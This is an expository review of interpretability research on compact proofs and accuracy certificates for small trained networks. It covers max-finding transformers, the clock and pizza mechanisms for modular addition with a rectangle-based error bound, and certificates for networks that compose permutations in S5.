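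Minimizing each part of a sum separately can give a very loose lower bound when both parts depend on the same quantity. Suppose *f* is 0 when *y* = 1 and 10 when *y* = 2, while *g* is about 10 when *y* = 1 and about 0 when *y* = 2, give or take 1 depending on a third quantity. The smallest possible sum is 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because it sets *y* to 1 in one part and 2 in the other. Moving the average of *g* for each *y* into *f* fixes this. The first part is then 10 for either value of *y*, the second varies only between −1 and 1, and the bound is 9 again. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. It raises the certified accuracy of their basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

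Some of the other proofs simplify whole tables. The table of attention scores has 64 nearly identical rows, one for each final number, so a single pattern, "larger numbers score higher", describes almost all of it. Any table is a sum of such patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In this table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. A table made of a single pattern is called rank one. The "low-rank" proofs work with one or two patterns and bound the effect of the rest.

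| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

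How a proof handles the remainder greatly affects its bound. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the answer, so only differences within a row of the remainder can. The proofs in the table use this fact. When Gross and colleagues bounded the remainder by its singular values alone, the bound from the low-rank attention proof fell from 67.5% to 28.4%, and the bound from the low-rank direct-path proof fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number four times, where no smaller number competes for attention.

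In total there were 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The researchers ran them on all 151 networks.

At this size the cubic proof clearly offers the best trade-off between computation and guaranteed accuracy. The basic sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth of the operations but guarantees 25 percentage points less accuracy, even though 2²⁵ operations take a modern computer only a fraction of a second. The proofs further down the table save no more operations. They would do so only with a much larger vocabulary, because one part of their operation count grows more slowly. They still have to compute the copying table *V* in full, and the operations this takes grow with *v*². Gross and colleagues could not shorten that part, and they suspect this is because they don't understand how the underlying matrices carry out the copying.

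### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

The last column of the table measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues count the numbers that the proof must calculate directly because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 × 64 entries, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two small ones for position. Together they have 12,800 entries, which rounds to the 2¹⁴ in the last column.

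Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and the researchers take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. But the measure partly guarantees this link, because each number a proof obtains directly takes some computation.

A more telling comparison applies the same proof to different networks. The claim that attention follows a single pattern is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. The ratio between the two largest singular values indicates how accurate it is, and averages about 620. Among proofs that rely on this claim, networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, and for between 22% and 42% in repeats with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. So a more faithful explanation seems to give a tighter bound for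 the same amount of computation, but much of the variation has other causes.

The relationship reverses when all the proofs are pooled, and proofs that use more of the explanation have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more of the explanation also simplify the network more, and each simplification loses some detail. The fair test of an explanation is therefore how tight a bound it gives for a given amount of computation.

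Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose using compact proofs this way, to grade explanations from other methods. They compare four approaches to interpreting networks and judge compact proofs promising because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Their assessment is not fully independent, since Jaburi wrote part of one of the proofs in the original study.

### Small errors that multiply

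The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. The first turns the final number into a list of 32 values, the last does the same for the other numbers, and the middle two transform such lists. Multiplying the matrices out makes this part of the proof computationally demanding. Replacing each matrix with its main pattern, and then bounding the combined effect of the four remainders, would take less computation.

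The single-pattern approximation of the finished table has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

Each matrix is the sum of a main pattern and a remainder, so the product of four expands into 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. Suppose that, in the term made of four remainders, each remainder is itself a single pattern. The output of one matrix then affects the result only to the extent that it points in the direction to which the next matrix responds. Two unrelated directions in 32 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√32, or 0.18. There are three places where one matrix feeds into the next, so only about 0.6% of the maximum possible effect would get through. A proof that uses only the size of each remainder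 must allow for perfect overlap at all three, and would overestimate this term by a factor of about 180.

Multiplying the matrices out can show that the overlaps are small, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. A proof that needs less computation would require a short reason why the remainders don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such reason exists. Training has left small irregularities in the weights that serve no purpose and have no description shorter than a full list. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for typical-case estimates, which would not be guarantees.

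This failure occurred in a network with one attention head. The researchers understood the network's mechanism well, and its real errors were tiny. More layers give such errors more chances to multiply.

### Longer sequences and larger networks

Longer inputs were much less of a problem. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and reused the same proofs. The cubic proof certified 94.1% accuracy for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Exhaustive testing could not give such a guarantee for twenty numbers, because there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences and checking them all would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3.

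The argument about pure sequences works because the smaller numbers can change without changing the correct answer. Gross and colleagues expect it to carry over to other tasks in which a network retrieves one element from its input. But changing any operand in an addition changes the sum, so a compact proof for an adder needs some other way of grouping inputs.

The researchers list further limits. Their network has no MLP and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most language models. The proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the network. It is also unclear whether the approach can scale to large models, which they think depends largely on whether anyone can explain those models faithfully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call scaling an open problem.

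People also had to write each proof by hand, for one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, of which Jason Gross is a corresponding author, describes this as the main obstacle to scaling and outlines a way round it. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's internal values at many layers at once, as combinations of features from a shared list. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

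The outlined proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after layer *l* ≤ K(l) × error before layer *l* + new error in layer *l*

Here K(l) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer doubled a difference, an error of 0.001 would grow to about 1 after ten layers, even without any new errors. The new error arises partly because features interact, meaning that the combined effect of two features on a hidden unit is not the sum of their separate effects. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and treats the rest as error.

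The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes short children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature input to a unit. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80%, but the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's internal values rose by 20%. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

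## An error bound for networks that add modulo a prime

The maximum-finding transformer had no MLP, but the networks that add modulo a prime rely on one. Each hidden unit, or neuron, in the MLP applies ReLU to a mixture of both operands, so the layer's output is not a sum of one term for *a* and another for *b*. A proof that takes less computation than exhaustive testing needs a short description of what hundreds of neurons do together.

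In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found such a description for one type of network and used it to derive an error bound. Their work builds on two earlier explanations of how these networks add, called the "clock" and the "pizza".

### Adding on a clock face

On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, each number sits 30 degrees further round than the last. You can add 10 and 3 by adding their angles, 300° and 90°. The total of 390° is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer adds modulo 113 in this way, on circles with 113 points.

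The numbers need not follow one another round the circle. At frequency *k*, each number sits *k* points further round than the one before, so the number *n* has the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The clock account gives each candidate answer *c* the logit

logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

summed over a handful of frequencies. As in the five-parameter network, the correct answer is at angle zero and gets the highest logit. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, with *k* = 1, the answer 1 has a logit of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 have 0.87, and the opposite number, 7, has −1.

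On a circle with 113 points, the neighbours of the correct answer have a logit of 0.998, so a single frequency leaves a tiny margin. Adding frequencies widens the margin, because an answer next to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To get the angle of the sum from the positions of the two operands, the network has to multiply:

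cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Attention makes this possible, since it multiplies information from the tokens by weights that themselves depend on the tokens.

### Adding inside a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. Constant attention can only add the two operands' positions together, which amounts to finding the midpoint between two points on the circle. That midpoint lies inside the circle, in one of the slices that belong to the possible answers, hence the name. The logit becomes

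logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The new first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, this distance is |cos 105°|, or 0.26. The correct answer's logit falls from 1 to 0.26 and its neighbours' from 0.87 to 0.22, so the margin shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03.

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle are worse. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Every logit is therefore zero for both pairs, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when *p* is odd, but with *p* = 59 the factor can still drop to 0.027. A second frequency helps here too, because operands that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 99.7% when they kept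 its three main circles.

The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle of *a* + *b*, so the network must double it. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the MLP can double the angle without any multiplication.

Whether training produces a clock or a pizza depends on the strength of the attention and the width of the network. Some networks combine both mechanisms, and many use neither. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% placed the numbers on circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Two networks with the same perfect score can therefore work differently, so a proof based on one mechanism must include a check that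 the network uses it.

### The step that both accounts checked by enumeration

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues identified what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and they could read the final step, from the neurons to the logits, off the weights. But they established what the MLP does in between by running it on every pair of operands. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on modular multiplication, nonetheless describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered", as Nanda and colleagues had also claimed.

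In those runs, ten weighted sums of the neurons' outputs closely followed the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*) that the clock account predicts. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each sum. This is strong evidence for the clock account, but variance is an average over all pairs and doesn't bound the error for any single pair.

Zhong and colleagues looked more closely at the neurons of a similar network without attention. They wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one of its circles, plotted the total for each position on the circle, and found that it nearly matched a cosine of twice the angle. The plot shows that the neurons double the angle, but it doesn't explain why these 44 sets of weights do so.

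Yip and colleagues object that an explanation of this kind is no shorter than the MLP. It also can't reduce the computation a proof needs, because someone who has to run the MLP on all pairs to confirm the explanation could instead run the whole network on them and count the correct answers.

### Each neuron as a rectangle

Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers to add modulo 59, with constant attention and 512 neurons each. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, long enough for the networks to reach 100% accuracy on all pairs. Since the accuracy was already known, the open question was whether a description of the neurons could replace checking every pair.

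The researchers analysed one network in detail. It uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every neuron responds mainly to one of these. Apart from a scaling factor, the input to a neuron is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ, the neuron's phase, is a fixed angle that differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron applies ReLU to this and then raises or lowers the logit of each answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + ψ), where ψ is a second fixed angle. Yip and colleagues noticed that ψ is almost exactly 2φ, and that the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread around the whole circle.

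These two regularities explain the doubling. Leave aside the factor with *a* − *b* for a moment. Each neuron then contributes a width, which is its overall strength, times a height, which is

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

Each neuron's width times its height is the area of a rectangle. The height traces a curve as φ goes round the circle, and the neurons' rectangles together approximate the area under that curve, which is its integral.

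The exact area takes a few lines to work out. Write θ for *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ and δ for *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Then *wc* + 2φ equals 2θ − δ, and the height is

ReLU(cos θ) · (cos 2θ · cos δ + sin 2θ · sin δ)

The term with sin 2θ contributes nothing to the area, because it has opposite signs at θ and −θ while ReLU(cos θ) is the same at both. ReLU also removes everything outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, where cos θ is negative. What remains is cos δ times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range. Since cos θ · cos 2θ = (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2, this integral is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3. Hence

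∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock logit, up to a constant.

The omitted factor, cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), is the same for all neurons of one frequency. If it is positive, it multiplies the result. If it is negative, it also flips the sign of the wave inside the ReLU, which is equivalent to adding half a turn to every φ. This adds a full turn to 2φ, so the flip has no effect on the result. In both cases the area is multiplied by the factor's absolute value, which gives the pizza formula.

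### A bound with one term per neuron

The approximation error is the difference between the rectangles and the true area. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2. The second half is linear and its integral is zero, so they set it aside and bound the error for the absolute value. The curve to consider is then

h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ)

and the area under it is (4/3) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

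This curve never rises or falls by more than 2 per unit of φ, so at a distance *x* from a neuron's phase it differs from the neuron's rectangle by at most 2*x*. For a rectangle of width *v* centred on the phase, the difference in area is at most *v*²/2, or 0.005 for a rectangle 0.1 wide. This limit is larger for an off-centre rectangle and depends only on the positions of its edges and the phase.

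Adding up these maximum errors gives the bound. The limit on the slope holds for every *a*, *b* and *c*, so one sum with a term for each neuron covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of two operands and an answer. For comparison, running an MLP of this size on all 3,481 pairs takes over 200 million multiplications for its first weight table alone.

Computing the sum requires the widths and phases, which must be extracted from the weights. Yip and colleagues leave a fully linear-time check of that step to future work.

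They tighten the bound by using the fact that *h* repeats every half turn. Placing all the phases on the same half of the circle makes the rectangles half as wide. They also add a term for the small differences between ψ and 2φ. For the network they analysed, the results were:

| Frequency | Bound on rectangle error | Bound on angle error | Total bound | Total as a share of typical output | True error as a share of typical output |
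|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The typical output is 0.85, the average size of (4/3) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Guessing zero every time, which requires no knowledge of the MLP, would give an average error of 0.85, or a relative error of 1. Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if it is smaller than that error. All four bounds are non-vacuous, but they are 11 to 16 times as large as the errors the researchers found by enumeration.

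Uneven spacing explains much of this. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If these had equal widths and were evenly spaced, the bound on the rectangle error would be about 0.09 instead of 0.46. But the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, which is almost as large as their average and about what randomly placed phases would give. The true error stays small because overestimates of the area in some places partly cancel underestimates in others. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate that cancellation, so their bound adds up the errors as if none cancelled.

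The bound also depends on the number of neurons per frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one-layer MLPs were found to use every available frequency, and one-layer transformers far fewer. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59, so a network with 512 neurons that used them all would have fewer than 18 neurons per frequency on average. The relative bound would then be about 0.66 even with perfect spacing, and well above 1 with spacing as uneven as in the real network.

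The description fits most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output, and Yip and colleagues continued with those. In 78 of the 100, the output angle was close to twice the phase at every frequency, and in 54 the phases were roughly evenly spread by the researchers' fairly lenient test.

The 100 networks contain 358 combinations of a network and a frequency. For 295 of these (82%), the true errors were all below 0.1. In absolute terms, the median bound for these 295 was 0.40, which is 47% of the 0.85 for the guess of zero. Selecting these cases makes the result look somewhat better, because enumeration had already shown that the description fits them.

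### From a small error to a correct answer

Yip and colleagues prove that, for each frequency, a certain sum over the neurons stays within a stated distance of the ideal wave. They don't prove that the network adds correctly on all 3,481 pairs, or give a lower bound on its accuracy.

A calculation from their published bounds, which is not in their paper, shows how far those bounds are from guaranteeing accuracy. It assumes that the four frequencies have equal weight and scales the ideal logits so that each frequency contributes at most 1.

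The easiest case is a pair with *a* = *b*, because the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| is then 1 at every frequency. The correct answer has a logit of 4. The strongest wrong answers are 19 away from it and have a logit of 0.66 + 0.29 + 0.08 + 0.86 = 1.89, so the margin is about 2.1. The four total bounds in the table add up to 1.86, or 1.4 after dividing by 4/3 to match the scale. Each logit could therefore be wrong by 1.4, and the difference between two logits by 2.8. That exceeds the margin, so the simple margin argument can't certify even these pairs. The errors found by enumeration, added up in the same way, come to only about 0.2.

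Bounding the error in the difference between the two logits gives a tighter bound, because both logits come from the same neurons and their worst errors generally can't coincide. The difference between two cosine waves of the same frequency is also a cosine wave, with a height of at most 2 and often much less, so the rectangle argument applies to it directly. For the answer 19 away, this gives a bound of about 1.4, which is below the margin of 2.1. The bound is also below the margin for every other wrong answer when *a* = *b*.

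Pairs with different operands are harder to certify. When *a* − *b* = 4, the contributions of the four frequencies are multiplied by 0.83, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.03. A wrong answer 20 away from the correct one is close to it on the first three circles and almost opposite it on the fourth. The fourth circle separates the two answers best, but the factor of 0.03 removes nearly all of its contribution. The margin is about 0.34, which is smaller than the error bound of about 0.38, so the argument can't certify the pair.

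When repeated for every difference between the operands and every wrong answer, this check fails only at differences of 4 and −4. Those make up 118 of the 3,481 pairs, so the other 96.6% would pass. The looseness of the rectangle bound is therefore less of an obstacle than it appears from the table. But 96.6% is not a certified accuracy for the trained network, because the network's frequencies don't have exactly equal weight and the calculation omits everything that the published bound omits.

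### Secondary frequencies

One of the omissions showed up in the logits. A network that adds by the pizza method should have logits that fit the pizza formula. But in the network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the clock formula accounts for 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula for only 86%. When they looked at only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula accounted for 99% and the clock formula for 85%.

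They trace the discrepancy to weaker frequencies in the same neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to frequency 12 usually responds slightly to 24 as well, and one at 22 responds to 44, which is equivalent to 15 on a circle of 59 points. Across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency is double the main one in about 84% of neurons. Its phase is also about double, plus half a turn. Treating the neurons as rectangles again, Yip and colleagues calculate that this secondary frequency adds

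−(π/2) · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit, scaled by the strength of the secondary response. If the operands are nearly opposite on the circle, *w*(*a* − *b*) is close to half a turn and its cosine is close to −1. The two minus signs cancel, and the term supports the correct answer just where the pizza formula is weakest. When *a* = *b*, the term reduces the correct logit, but the pizza formula has plenty of margin there. The logits end up depending less on *a* − *b*, which makes them look more like a clock's.

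Zhong and colleagues had already seen something similar in their pizza network. Besides its three main circles, it had three "accompanying pizzas" that place the numbers at twice the frequency, and their formula for these has the same form as the term above. Removing the accompanying circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, or about ten more wrong pairs, but a proof of 100% accuracy has to cover those pairs too.

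The published bound also omits the main frequency's contribution through the linear half of the ReLU, which is zero in the ideal integral but may not be in a sum over 512 neurons. It leaves out the MLP's constant offsets and the paths that carry the operands to the logits without passing through the MLP. The bound therefore doesn't cover the whole MLP, let alone the whole network. Yip and colleagues leave a bound that includes every term to future work. Their approach, like the maximum-finding proofs, also takes a lot of manual work.

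### Later proofs about constructed networks

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have completed that step by certifying a trained network's accuracy on modular addition. Several papers from these years prove that a network can add modulo *p*, but their proofs concern networks whose weights follow a formula.

Two papers study what happens as the number of neurons grows without limit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives each neuron a random phase for each operand and sets its output angle to the sum of the two phases. If the two phases are equal, the output angle is twice the input phase, as Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for weights that follow cosine or square waves. These theorems help explain why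 randomly scattered phases work so well, but they give no guarantee for a particular network with 512 neurons.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves an exact result for a network of finite size. Its construction uses at most 4*p* + 2 neurons, or 238 for *p* = 59, and returns the right answer for every pair, even if each operand is off by up to 1/16. But it takes the operands as ordinary numbers rather than separate tokens, so it does not need circles and is little help in explaining how trained networks add.

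*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) comes closer to covering trained networks. It proves a margin for constructed networks. It also shows that any network of the type it studies will probably do well on new questions if it fits its training examples with a large enough margin. This assurance is statistical, like the one from testing a random sample.

In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of neural networks from specifications. One of the networks is an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds. Exhaustive testing confirmed that it is exact on every input. Its internal values are integers small enough for 32-bit floating point to represent exactly, so rounding can't invalidate the result.

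Wu and colleagues certified the accuracy of whole trained networks two months before Yip and colleagues' paper, though only for simpler ones.

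## Accuracy certificates for networks that compute group operations

Wu and colleagues certified networks that combine permutations instead of numbers. Their method is still relevant to addition, because combining permutations and adding modulo *p* are both group operations.

A group is a set with a rule, written ⋆, for combining any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, so that (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c equals a ⋆ (b ⋆ c). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 form a group under addition modulo *p*, with 0 as the identity and *p* − *a* as the inverse of *a*. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses this group as its standard example.

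The group S₅ contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Number the places 1 to 5. Let *a* swap the objects in places 1 and 2, and let *b* move the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. Then *a* ⋆ *b* means *b* first and *a* second:

- The object in place 1 goes to 2 and then back to 1.
- The object in place 2 goes to 3 and stays there.
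- The object in place 3 goes to 1 and then to 2.

So *a* ⋆ *b* swaps places 2 and 3, while *b* ⋆ *a* swaps places 1 and 3. Order matters in S₅, unlike in addition.

There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions and 120 possible answers. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes the task as completing the group's multiplication table from a sample of its entries. The network has the one-line form given earlier, with *a*, *b* and *c* now standing for permutations.

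### How the networks combine permutations

Wu and colleagues found that the hidden units use a small set of vectors that the group permutes. The easiest case to picture is S₄, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects. If the objects sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. The researchers recovered such a tetrahedron from the weights of a trained network. The corresponding set for S₅ has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each place an object can occupy.

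The network also has a fixed direction in that space. Call a point's position along this direction its height, and write h(k) for the height of place *k*. There is one hidden unit for each pair of places (*i*, *j*), or several that together act as one, which makes 25 pairs. The unit for (*i*, *j*) computes

ReLU( h(a⁻¹(i)) − h(b(j)) )

and lowers the logit of every candidate answer that moves an object from place *j* to place *i*. Here b(j) is the place to which *b* moves the object from *j*, and a⁻¹(i) is the place from which *a* moves an object to *i*. If the correct answer takes *j* to *i*, these must be the same place, since *a* picks up the object where *b* left it. The two heights are then equal and the unit outputs zero, so the correct answer never loses anything. A wrong answer always loses something if the five heights differ.

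Adding up the losses gives

logit(c) = constant − Σₖ ReLU( h(σ(k)) − h(k) ), where σ = a⁻¹ ⋆ c ⋆ b⁻¹

The permutation σ is the discrepancy between the candidate and the correct answer, and it is the identity when the candidate is correct. In modular addition, the corresponding discrepancy is *c* − *a* − *b*. The logit depends only on σ, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance.

Their general formula covers other groups and other sets of vectors:

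logit(c) = −Σ (v · ρ(σ)v′) × ReLU( d · (v − v′) )

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors *v* and *v*′ in the set, *d* is the fixed direction, and ρ(σ) is the matrix that moves the vectors according to σ. For the five points of S₅, the researchers prove that no wrong answer can have a higher logit than the correct one, for any direction *d*.

Suppose the five heights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The constant and the correct answer's logit are then both 4. In the example above, the candidate that leaves everything in place has a σ that swaps places 1 and 3, which lowers its logit by 2, to 2. The wrong answers with the highest logits are those whose σ swaps two neighbouring places. Their logits are 3, so the margin is 1 on all 14,400 questions.

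The trained networks also use the sign of a permutation, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. Two hidden units, together with the table *w*, can add the sign of σ to each logit. In the toy example, this raises the correct logit to 5 and lowers the closest rivals to 2, because a single swap is odd. The best remaining rivals have a logit of 3, so the margin doubles to 2. But a theorem by Jeong and colleagues implies that a network that receives only the signs of the operands can answer at most one question in 60 correctly.

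A real network approximates a weighted sum of several such circuits. Some circuits use larger sets of vectors than others, and a complete circuit needs one unit for each pair, so a set of ten vectors requires 100 units. This explains why networks learn some sets more often than others. Earlier researchers were puzzled that networks strongly favoured one of two four-dimensional options, but the favoured one needs only 25 units, while the other needs 100.

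### The verifier's four steps

The verifier is the program that computes the certificate. It takes the proposed explanation as a list that assigns each hidden unit its vectors and direction.

The verifier first builds the idealised model. It checks that the group permutes the listed vectors, that the direction is the same throughout each set, and that every pair of vectors has the same total weight. It then writes new versions of the tables *l*, *r*, *u* and *w* that follow the formula exactly.

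The second step is to find the idealised model's margin, which takes only one run of the model, on any question. The logits depend only on σ, so changing the question assigns the same 120 values to different candidates and leaves the margin unchanged. Brute force would compute 120 logits for each of the 14,400 questions.

The verifier has no such shortcut for the real network, because its weights only roughly follow the pattern. In the third step, the verifier bounds the distance between the two networks separately for every pair of operands. It calculates the correct answer's logit in both networks and takes the difference. For the 119 wrong answers, it uses a single upper limit that adds up the errors from the output weights *u*, the values of the hidden units, and the constants *w*.

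The effect of errors in the output weights on one answer is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is a weight error times a hidden value. This sum can't exceed the length of the list of weight errors times the length of the list of hidden values (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The verifier finds the longest list of weight errors among the 120 answers once, and then computes only one new length for each question. The drawback is that it must assume the errors line up with the hidden values as harmfully as possible.

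Finally, the verifier counts the pairs on which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of the 14,400 is the certified accuracy.

With 128 hidden units, brute force takes about 128 × 120³, or 221 million, multiplications. The verifier does several calculations, each taking on the order of 128 × 120², or 1.8 million, multiplications. It saves work by not computing every logit, but it still goes through every pair of operands. Ten-digit addition has 10²⁰ pairs, which would be too many. Wu and colleagues also prove a looser limit that uses the largest hidden values any operand can produce. It needs only one pass through the weight tables, but their experiments used the tighter version.

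Jason Gross, who worked on both this study and the maximum-finding one, said in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), that bounding the distance is fiddly and gives little insight, but that the same techniques worked for finding the maximum, for group operations and for modular addition. The symmetry argument, by contrast, is specific to the task. Someone who wants to certify a new kind of adder could therefore reuse much of the third step, but would need a new idealised model.

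### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same random 40% of the questions, starting from different random weights. Brute force gave a mean accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The verifier certified an accuracy of 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds per network.

Almost none of the networks had a bound close to that average. The verifier certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and certified nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted their explanation, with a mean bound of 91.7%. These 55 account for the entire overall average, so the networks that did not fit the explanation must have received bounds of practically zero. Ten networks fitted the explanation but had bounds below 95%, and the published averages imply that the mean bound for these ten was between 54% and 77%.

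The symmetry probably explains why so few bounds fall in the middle. The idealised margin is the same for every question, so only differences in the distance can make one question pass and another fail. If the distance varies little, nearly all questions pass or fail together. One network could then have a bound near 100% while another with slightly larger errors has a bound near 0%. With a less symmetric task, some questions would have wider margins than others, and the bound would fall more gradually as errors grew.

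A further test supports the idealised model as a description of the networks that fitted it. When the researchers replaced all of these networks' weights with the idealised ones, the loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account, fell in every case. The irregularities that the verifier has to allow for therefore do not help these networks answer.

Brute force took only three times as long as the verifier, although by the rough count above it does over a hundred times as many multiplications, so at this size other work evidently takes up much of the verifier's time. The 0.75 seconds also don't include the time spent searching for the explanation. An automatic procedure produced the list of vectors and directions for each network, and because one of its steps was unreliable, the researchers ran it several times and kept the list that gave the best bound. This selection can't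 invalidate the certificate, since the bound holds for any list. But with the search included, testing all 14,400 questions would have been a faster way to learn the accuracy of one of these networks.

Gross defended leaving out the search when he spoke to Filan. He uses "compact proof" to mean one that is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. Checking time is a reasonable measure of how much an explanation compresses a network, which was the purpose of the study, but it is less useful for estimating how much work it takes to obtain a guarantee.

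The researchers also tried two methods of bounding the loss, but neither gave a meaningful result. The certificates therefore show that many answers are right, but not how confident the networks are in them.

### Accurate networks with a bound of zero

The 45 networks that did not fit were as accurate as the rest. They departed from the explanation in two ways.

In some networks, different units measured height along different directions. The directions all lay in one plane, but the symmetry argument needs a single direction. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that training had converged to a poorer solution.

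Other networks lacked units for some of the pairs. If no unit covers the pair (*i*, *j*), moving an object from *j* to *i* does not lower a wrong answer's score. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer units, much as networks that add modulo *p* approximate an integral.

Neither departure necessarily produces a wrong answer. In the five-point case, each existing unit still compares two heights along its own direction, so it still outputs zero whenever the correct answer makes the move that the unit penalises. But the penalty on wrong answers now depends on the question, so a margin found on one question no longer applies to the others, and checking the idealised model on every question would take as long as brute force. The networks may be as reliable as before, but the quicker argument for their reliability no longer works.

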